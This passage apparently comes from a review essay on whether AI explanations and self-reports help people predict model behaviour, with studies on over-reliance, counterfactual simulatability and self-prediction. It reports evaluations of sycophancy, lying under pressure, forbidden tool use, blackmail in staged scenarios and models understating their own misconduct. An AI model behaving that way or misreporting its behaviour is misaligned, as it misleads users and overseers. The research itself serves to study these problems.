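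Ratings for shapes also rose, from 2.08–2.31 to 2.53–2.95. Part of that rise may have been justified, because the systems could still detect shapes, but the rise for colour can't have been. With explanations, the gap between the shape and colour ratings widened for computer-generated scenes and narrowed for photographs, so the explanations were at best an unreliable clue to the defect. Each participant saw a mixture of answers from several systems, so they couldn't gradually learn how any one system behaved. The systems were small models built for this task, and a modern chatbot might explain its answers differently.

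The effect depends on the form of explanation. *EUCA* (2021) describes an experiment by Cai and colleagues with 1,150 players of an online drawing game, in which a program guesses what the player has drawn. Players who saw similar drawings as an explanation felt they understood the program better and thought it more capable. Contrasting examples did not always improve players' opinion of the program, because the examples sometimes exposed its limitations.

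### Explaining the whole model instead

A global explanation might help people avoid the unsupported conclusions they can draw from local ones. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared the two types for models that predict heart disease. The local explanation stated the rule the model had used to classify a patient as high risk. The global explanation listed every rule in the decision tree that leads to high risk and identified the one that applied to this patient. The 49 participants in the analysis saw an easy and a hard version of both types, as well as a list of features based on SHAP.

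Participants rated how well they understood what the model would do with another patient, and their ratings did not differ significantly between local and global explanations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings were 0.71 (easy) and 0.67 (hard) for local explanations, and 0.72 and 0.74 for global ones. But when participants had to select the features that mattered to the model, they made more errors with global explanations (19 and 30 per cent) than with local ones (7 and 13 per cent). Many confused the different measures of cholesterol. In the hard versions, about half or more left out a feature that the explanation had introduced with "even if", as in "high risk even if not a heavy smoker".

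This comparison favours local explanations because the correct answer for a local explanation included only the features in one rule, while the correct answer for a global explanation included every feature in the tree. Someone could therefore get a perfect score with a local explanation and know nothing about the other rules. The experiment does show that people miss more of a longer explanation without noticing, since their ratings did not fall with their accuracy. Eleven participants strongly preferred local explanations, 16 strongly preferred global ones, and the other 22 had weaker preferences but rated the global ones highest.

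According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), an experiment by Nourani and colleagues suggests that people form more accurate mental models if they see a higher-level explanation before detailed explanations of individual cases.

### Generalising from answers alone

Most people who use a chatbot see answers and judge from them what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these judgements the human generalisation function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the strength of a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, after the person has seen its answer to another question x′. These beliefs influence where people use the model, and therefore how well it performs in use:

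performance in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x)

Here h(x | f) is the share of the model's use that goes to question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if not. An ordinary benchmark fixes the shares in advance, but in practice they depend on what people think of the model.

A better model can have a higher error rate in use. Suppose a weak model can do only arithmetic, while a strong one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. People soon notice that the weak model can't do calculus, so they use it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers. They see the strong model solve a difficult calculus problem and start using it for all three kinds of question. If they ask each kind equally often, a third of its answers are wrong.

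To measure how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. A participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people left their estimate unchanged, so the researchers used an algorithm to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. As a result, the collection contains more changes of belief than ordinary use would produce.

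The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict these changes in belief from the text of the two questions and whether the earlier answer was right. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that errors influence people more than successes. Across random pairs, the average predicted probability of a changed belief was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

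Vafa and colleagues then compared the beliefs that BERT predicted with the actual performance of eight models, on 500 random pairs of questions. For each pair, the score was

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not, b is the predicted belief, and α is the cost of trusting a wrong answer relative to the benefit of trusting a right one. They divided the total by the highest score possible for that model. An α of 1 suits someone who uses a model when they are more than 50 per cent sure of it, and an α of 99 suits someone who wants to be 99 per cent sure. At the 50 per cent threshold, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and the much weaker Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. At 99 per cent the order was reversed, with 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca.

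The paper's warning that more capable models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences is based on this reversal, which is weaker evidence than it seems. At the 99 per cent threshold, almost the whole score depends on the questions a model got wrong. The scores imply that people would have been a little over 60 per cent confident in either model's wrong answers, with a difference of only a percentage point or two between the models. Because each score is divided by the model's own maximum, GPT-4 also gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes, so it could have the lowest score and still lead to fewer bad decisions overall. Nobody in the experiment chose where to use GPT-4. The overconfidence, which was similar for all eight models, seems a more important result than the reversal.

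Its likely cause is that models' abilities aren't correlated in the way people's are. Llama-2, one of the larger models tested, kept track of which football player was in which position in one puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. People who had seen the correct answer had become more confident that the model would solve the other puzzle. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a similar example from work published in 2025, in which models that could define a concept such as metaphor often failed to recognise examples of it. The models in Vafa and colleagues' comparison date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so the ranking may no longer hold. People's expectations may also have changed with experience, which is why Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating the survey over time.

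### Relying on right and wrong answers

A person can decide whether to accept an answer without knowing how the model behaves in general, and explanations directly influence that decision. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants, in which people who saw explanations were more likely to accept a model's decisions, including the wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is called over-reliance.

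In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it. In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw one prepared response from a fictional chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. The explanations were supporting details of the kind chatbots usually give and did not necessarily reflect how the model had arrived at its answer.

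| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of participants' accuracy on Theta's right and wrong answers, because Theta was right half the time. Agreement with wrong answers shown alone was high because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

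The harm from explanations depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If Theta had been right nine times out of ten and people had behaved the same way, explanations alone would have raised their accuracy from about 63 to 72 per cent, and sources alone only to 69 per cent. When a chatbot is that accurate, it is often sensible to let an explanation persuade you. But people need to know how often the chatbot is right on questions of this kind, and neither the explanations nor the sources included that information.

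Participants could also write a follow-up question. When Theta's answer was right and had no sources, 71 per cent did so if the answer came without an explanation, but only 28 per cent did if it came with one. When the answer was wrong, the figures were 65 and 28 per cent. An explanation can therefore make people less likely to ask further questions that might reveal a chatbot's weaknesses.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, which could have alerted people to the error. In one, the model answered yes to the question about Brazil and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7 per cent of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, so other features of those questions may account for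 part of the difference.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Opening a source may not explain the whole difference, because more careful people may have been more likely to click. The links also led mostly to accurate and relevant pages, which users can't always count on.

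### What short experiments leave open

Most of these experiments were short. A typical participant spent 12 minutes on Vafa and colleagues' survey, 13 on Xuan and colleagues' and 15 on Kim and colleagues' main experiment. Kim and colleagues never told participants during the experiment whether Theta had been right, and participants couldn't see replies to their follow-up questions. People who use a chatbot at work for months, by contrast, may discover its mistakes when a client complains or a calculation fails. They can also ask the same question twice and notice that the answers differ.

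Experience could correct the errors described here or make them worse. Sieker and colleagues cite a study by Dhuliawala and colleagues in which a few confident wrong answers were enough to damage people's trust, which then recovered slowly. But someone who sees many good answers in a row may stop checking, and users can't learn from mistakes they don't notice.

More time with explanations may not be enough for people to understand a model. In Chromik and colleagues' study, moderated participants explored the loan model for 9.8 minutes on average and online participants for 3.8, yet their test scores differed by only 0.2 of a question. The two groups came from different populations, so this is a rough comparison. To find out what people learn over months, researchers would have to follow the same users, record how often they accept the model's answers, and repeatedly test whether they can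 predict which questions it will get wrong.

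## Whether an explanation of one answer helps predict the next

People who learn something about a model from an explanation should become better at predicting what it will answer next. Researchers can test this without knowing what happened inside the model. They record the model's answer to an original question, together with its explanation, and then ask the same model a changed version, called a counterfactual question. A predictor, who may be a person or another language model, sees the original question, the model's answer and the counterfactual question, and predicts the new answer. The predictor then makes the prediction again with the explanation in view. The difference in accuracy measures what the explanation contributed:

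simulatability gain = A(with explanation) − A(without explanation)

Here A is the share of predictions that match the model's actual answers.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used a question about whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. GPT-4 answered no. Its explanation mentioned the different shapes and weights, but also that Oscars exist to honour acting and that the game would damage them. In the counterfactual question, someone had modified the Oscars to match standard pins in size, shape and weight. The explanation doesn't rank the reasons, so a predictor will expect a yes if they think shape and weight were decisive, or another no if they think the damage was. A prediction counts as right if it matches GPT-4's answer, even if that answer is silly.

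In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model's answers by having them make predictions before and after seeing an explanation. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to large language models in 2023. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that says dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was correct. The 2023 study measured people's accuracy only when they had the explanation, so its results don't show how accurate they would have been with the answer alone.

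### What the explanation adds to the answer

The same gap affects the experiments of Limpijankit and colleagues, who extended the test to longer texts. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so they split each explanation into points and checked how many appeared in the model's next output. GPT-4 Turbo summarised news articles and gave medical suggestions. Student annotators found 81 per cent of the expected points in the new summaries when the model had explained before answering, and 89 per cent when it had explained afterwards. For medical suggestions, the figures were 51 and 59 per cent.

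One detail can change medical advice a great deal. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if they add that they have just started a high-caffeine supplement, it might tell them to stop taking it. Part of the difference may also come from measurement error, because GPT-4 Turbo correctly split 96 per cent of the summary explanations into points but only 57 per cent of the medical ones.

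The high figures for summaries are less impressive than they look. The researchers had told the model to keep these explanations abstract, and a point such as "include the key event" fits almost any news summary, so a reader could have predicted it without an explanation.

Hong and Roth did include a comparison without explanations. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and changed the questions in seven ways. With explanations, the accuracy of a weak predictor (GPT-3.5) rose by about 30 percentage points on average, and that of a stronger one (GPT-4.1) by about 15. But these predictors could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong prediction. In one condition, GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's answers from its chain of thought:

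| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which GPT-3.5 made a guess | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 47.6% | 80.7% |
| Correct, out of the guesses it made | 84.3% | 88.2% |

Most of the 33-point gain came from GPT-3.5 guessing more often. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, the gain would have been about 16 points. Across all conditions, accuracy on the guesses made rose by only two or three points on average for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1.

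The 28 human participants had to choose yes or no every time. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On questions that use an "if" to change a condition, like the one about the modified Oscars, they did worse than random guessing both without explanations (36 per cent) and with them (40 per cent).

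The participants' notes suggest that people did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question, and badly when they relied on a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

### Predicting decisions about similar cases

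*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of self-explanations. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The models decided, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. Each counterfactual question described another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Using existing cases avoided the impossible combinations of features that artificial changes can produce.

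Every model's explanations helped. Averaged over five predictors, the gain ranged from 3.8 points for the smallest model to 10.8 for the best. Mayne and colleagues also divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = [A(with) − A(without)] / [1 − A(without)]

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent. The normalised gain was 9.55 / 27.5, so explanations removed about 35 per cent of the predictors' errors.

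The size of the gain depended heavily on the predictor:

| Predictor | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | False expectation of change, without | False expectation of change, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
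| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

The last two columns show how often a predictor expected a different answer when the model gave the same one. Explanations corrected many of these mistakes, especially for the weaker predictors. However, a predictor who knew how often the model changes its answer between similar cases might have avoided some of them without any explanation.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. The normalised gain was 42.8 per cent for diabetes cases and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4 per cent, so predictors did better without its explanations.

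In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. Anyone who believed this would expect the car to continue straight if the men and women swapped places, but in that case GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

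Some failed predictions have nothing to do with the explanation, because a model can answer the same question differently on another run. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect for two models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. A predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent, while the real predictors reached 35.6 per cent. Random variation therefore explains less than half of the shortfall.

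### Different kinds of explanation

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions turned into sentences. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another, randomly chosen question about the same passage. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

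| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and tokens | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Most influential token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

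A fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence worked far better than a more fluent rewriting of the attribution. Single tokens were useless, presumably because a token like "1263" means little without its context.

Chains of thought helped most, partly because they contained information about the passage. One counterfactual question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would give a date. When it was shown the model's reasoning about the original question, which included the fact that the passage didn't mention such an office, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite order for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations of about 135 words helped more than chains of thought about five times as long. This may be because the predictor in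 their test already had a complete description of each case.

If an explanation mostly supplies facts about the case, another model's explanation should help nearly as much as the model's own. To check this, Hong and Roth gave GPT-5 mini one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when predicting Llama's own answers and 18.2 on average when predicting those of the other two models. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for the Gemma 3 models.

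Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent across model families but accounts for only about a tenth of the benefit. Most of what these explanations convey is therefore a sensible reason for the answer that any capable model could give. Such reasons help predict a model that behaves sensibly, but they help much less when the model has an unusual tendency.

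### When the behaviour is unusual

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. They had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour and edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma claimed that they ran from 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after Claude renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

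The predictors read a conversation and judged whether a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The edits that made no difference were hard to rule out, because the investigating model had selected them as promising enough to test. Self-explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

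Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help either. When the model under study was Gemma, Opus 4.8 ranked an edit that mattered above one that didn't about 81 per cent of the time, both without the tools and with each of them. The tools' output often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

In another case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning sensibly cited the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the title from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses, a drop that the reasoning gave readers no cause to expect.

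These results probably differ from Mayne and colleagues' mainly because the cases were different. A patient record has a short list of features, and an explanation that names the important ones helps a predictor decide which changes matter. A long conversation contains many possible causes, and Karvonen and colleagues deliberately selected surprising behaviour. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) also used difficult questions, keeping only those where the model and the predictor disagreed about the correct answer. On two of its datasets, gpt-oss-120b's chain of thought improved the predictor's score by only 1.5 points over the answer alone.

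Predictor strength also matters, since strong predictors already do well without explanations. But it can't explain the whole disagreement, because in Karvonen and colleagues' study the original models' explanations didn't help even the weak predictors.

### Training models to give more useful explanations

Hase and Potts turned the prediction test into a training method that rewards a model when its reasoning lets a predictor work out the model's other answers. In one version, they planted a cue in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer, and the predictor had to work out what the model would answer without the cue. Before the model was trained on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the predictor detected 12 per cent of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer. After training, it detected 87 per cent, with false alarms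 in fewer than 3 per cent of the other cases.

In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's doughnut and said they thought it wasn't. The trained model reasoned that most people would consider it wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view. It still deferred to the user, but a reader could now see this from what it wrote.

The improvement was much smaller without planted cues. On ordinary counterfactual questions, the contribution of the reasoning rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one dataset and from 1.5 to 3 on another, and training did not help on a broad test of knowledge. Training on cues did not carry over to ordinary questions, and it barely carried over to cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The models had apparently learned to report one kind of influence, which is useful if that is the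 kind a user is worried about.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their two models on tens of thousands of explanations backed by experiments with edited prompts. The models learned to give specific causes and to name edits that would change their behaviour, but these explanations were often wrong. They helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which predicted better from the conversation alone. A specific explanation is easier to test than a vague one, but it can do more harm to someone who believes it without testing.

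Training the models to answer yes or no about whether an edit would matter worked better, bringing them close to the accuracy of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. But Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that the models relied on privileged self-knowledge. When they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of the two, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did.

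### From similar cases to general behaviour

Suppose the firm's hiring chatbot gives different decisions to the male and female versions of an application in 10 per cent of matched pairs, with 7.5 per cent favouring the man and 2.5 per cent the woman. This produces the five-point gap discussed earlier. Someone who always predicts the same decision for both versions will be right 90 per cent of the time, so a person can score well on a prediction test without knowing about a gap that affects thousands of applicants. Even a perfect explanation could raise that person's accuracy by only ten points.

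Mayne and colleagues' results should be read with the same caution. When their models predicted people's incomes, explanations were no more likely to mislead every predictor when the second case differed from the first in sex, race or age. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests the explanations weren't especially misleading about those features. But if sex rarely changes a decision, predictors will rarely go wrong by ignoring it. The researchers found a possible bias in the pedestrian dilemma only because they compared the model's decisions before and after swapping the men and women.

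Prediction tests also don't measure how often a model is wrong. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's answer, so someone could predict every answer and share all the model's mistakes. The finding about randomNum describes a kind of input on which Gemma tends to err, but it came from repeated experiments rather than Gemma's own explanation, and it doesn't show how often programmers give Gemma code with misleading names. The tests don't use training history either, so two models with different training data would get the same score if their answers and explanations were the same.

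Researchers could make the test more informative by drawing the next questions at random from everything users ask, instead of choosing variants of one question. They could also ask predictors for rates, such as the share of women and of men who would get an interview, and compare these with the measured rates.

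## Whether a model can describe its own general behaviour

The applicant could ask the chatbot whether it marks women down or misreads résumés like hers, instead of using explanations. Its reply would be a self-report, a statement about how it tends to behave rather than why it gave one answer. *Position* (2026) argues for optimising language models for self-consistency. It distinguishes statements that compare particular inputs, such as which of two requests a model would refuse, from statements of a general property, such as "My accuracy on math questions is ~70%".

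Researchers can check a model's statement about its general behaviour by measuring how often the behaviour occurs. But a match doesn't show that the statement draws on information about that particular model. Most chatbots do badly in the same exam subjects, so a model could correctly list its own weak subjects by describing chatbots in general, which its training data covers. A fair test therefore also needs predictions made without any information about the particular model, for comparison.

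### Comparing predicted rates with measured ones

Blandfort and Pawar (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026) ran such a test with nine evaluations and twelve model entries. Six entries were small or medium-sized models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning before answering.

Each evaluation measures a rate for the model under several conditions. In the evaluation of sycophancy (giving in to what users want to hear), the model answers exam questions, and the user then insists on a different option. Each exam subject is a condition, and the rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. Blandfort and Pawar also asked the model to predict, for each subject, how many times out of 100 it would change its answer in this situation, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and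 measured rates. A correlation of +1 means that the predicted rates rise in a straight line with the measured rates, and 0 means that the predictions don't help to identify the subjects in which the model gives in more often. A model that predicts the same number for every subject scores 0.

The measured rates are imprecise too. A model that can answer 70 per cent of law questions will often score anywhere between 60 and 80 per cent on a set of 20, so even a perfect predictor wouldn't reach a correlation of +1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could expect, the noise ceiling, by simulating repeated measurements and checking how well they agreed:

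noise ceiling = √reliability

Reliability is the correlation between the simulated repeats. If it is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, so a correlation of 0.4 is half the maximum. Without this correction, a low correlation might only mean that there was nothing measurable to predict. Blandfort and Pawar left out 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, nine because the model never misbehaved in any of the test conditions and six because the measurements were too noisy.

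The table shows the correlations for four ways of predicting a model's behaviour. In the first, a direct self-report, the model saw only a description of the situation. In the second, it saw the exact test items and predicted its own result on each. The third, a control, used the same items but asked about "capable AI agents in general". The fourth used the average measured behaviour of the other models.

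| Behaviour | Direct self-report | Self-report with test items | AI in general, with test items | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different decisions for different demographic groups | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Correct answers by exam subject | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
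| Lying under pressure | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Handing that customer over to a human | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| Blackmail, leaks or lethal inaction in staged scenarios | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Average over all combinations | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.53 |

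Direct self-reports were close to useless. Letting the models read the test items helped, but the typical correlation was only 27 per cent of the noise ceiling. The models did just as well when asked about AI in general rather than themselves, so the improvement came from reading the items and not from self-knowledge.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion. When the models predicted their own results from the test items, the average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's results better (+0.35) than its own answers did (+0.24). A model's answers also fitted the other models' behaviour almost as well as its own behaviour (+0.25 against +0.27). Blandfort and Pawar then gave each model a record of its measured rates in other conditions. The model's predictions reached +0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached +0.28 as an outside analyst using the same record.

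### Errors and bias

A user who asks a chatbot about its mistakes and a user who asks about its bias face different problems. Models tend to be weak in the same exam subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in accuracy between subjects is specific to one model. They calculate this share as

1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation with the other models' average behaviour and c is the noise ceiling. There is very little for a model to know about itself here, and published test results for similar models are a much better guide to its weak subjects than anything it could say.

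For demographic bias, the share specific to one model was about three quarters, so a model with self-knowledge could have told users a great deal that they couldn't learn from other models. The direct self-reports contained none of this information. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each gap between two groups was estimated from about 50 decisions per group, so the standard error of the difference can be as high as ten percentage points, and five of the twelve entries were too noisy to include. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,530 cases per group, according to the sample-size formula given earlier.

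After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that the other models' behaviour could predict, the self-reports with test items still had a correlation of +0.12 with what remained, mostly in the evaluations of bias and sycophancy. This correlation could reflect a little self-knowledge, or it could come from features of the items that affect AI systems generally but happened not to affect the other models in this pool.

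The study also cannot rule out that better models describe their own behaviour slightly more accurately. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the direct self-reports of the frontier models were 0.02 more accurate than those of the smaller ones, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. For the long tasks with tools, the models saw only the opening situation, so their predictions may have been poor partly because a long interaction is hard to foresee.

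### Flattering answers

Correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted rates are too high or too low overall. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than the rates they predicted for AI in general. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, the rates they predicted for themselves were 7 points higher.

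The wording of the question explains part of this. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar asked about a typical AI instead of "you" and changed nothing else. The share of answers that were exactly zero fell from 72 to 49 per cent. Models seem to answer "Would you do this?" with a policy ("I would not"), and a question about AI in general with an estimate of how often it happens. Naming the misconduct also strengthens the denial. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first predicted that it would choose the high-scoring answer 75 per cent of the time. When the prompt spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to zero.

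Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking a model about AI in general, rather than about itself, where nobody can measure the behaviour directly. This removes much of the model's bias in its own favour, but it doesn't make individual estimates more accurate. Across all the evaluations, the average error was 27 percentage points for the general question and 25 for direct self-reports. For lying under pressure, models underestimated their own rate by 34 percentage points, and the general question reduced this to 19. For choosing wrong answers that earn points, self-reports were only 2 percentage points too low on average, while the general question gave estimates 31 too high. Because the error in self-reports varies so much between behaviours, a user can't correct a self-report by adding a standard amount to it.

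### Predicting a single response

Models do better when the question is about one response. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict simple properties of what they would write. For example, a model might have to predict the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Models did badly at first, so the researchers trained each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If a model knows something about itself that outsiders can't learn from its behaviour, it should predict itself better than the second model does.

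Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o were each better at predicting their own behaviour on new tasks than the other model was. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 per cent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 per cent. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training, without telling it about the change. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

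The ability did not extend to longer responses, such as a film review, for which the models did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model runs through its response internally before reporting on it, which would work only for short responses. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would give in to a user's doubts (74.5 per cent, against 76.5 for GPT-4o), which is closer to what a user would want to know.

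Later results are mixed. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction, but they cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that did find one, for hints planted in questions. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, which also held for the Gemma 3 models, although these have no hidden reasoning to draw on.

A model's internal activity can also contain information about a coming response that doesn't appear in its words. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it finished reading a prompt. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's later behaviour from this activity. The probe made a prediction only when its confidence was above a level at which it had been right at least 90 per cent of the time on earlier examples. In a test with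 malicious and harmless prompts, it predicted whether the model would refuse for 83 per cent of the prompts, and over 90 per cent of those predictions were right. On text classification tasks, skipping the model's written reasoning whenever the probe was confident enough reduced computation by 65 per cent on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

The probe failed to predict whether the answer would be wrong, which is the question that matters most to users. Ashok and May think this is because the prediction depends on knowledge the model lacks. For example, a model that is mistaken about a drug dose has no separate internal record of the correct dose to check its answer against.

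### Summarising the answers a model might have given

The full range of answers a model might give to the same question falls between one answer and general behaviour. The hiring chatbot in the earlier example had a 57 per cent probability of giving the applicant a 6 and a 35 per cent probability of giving her a 7. An honest summary would be "most likely a 6, but quite possibly a 7". From this she would learn how firm her mark was, but not how the chatbot marks other people.

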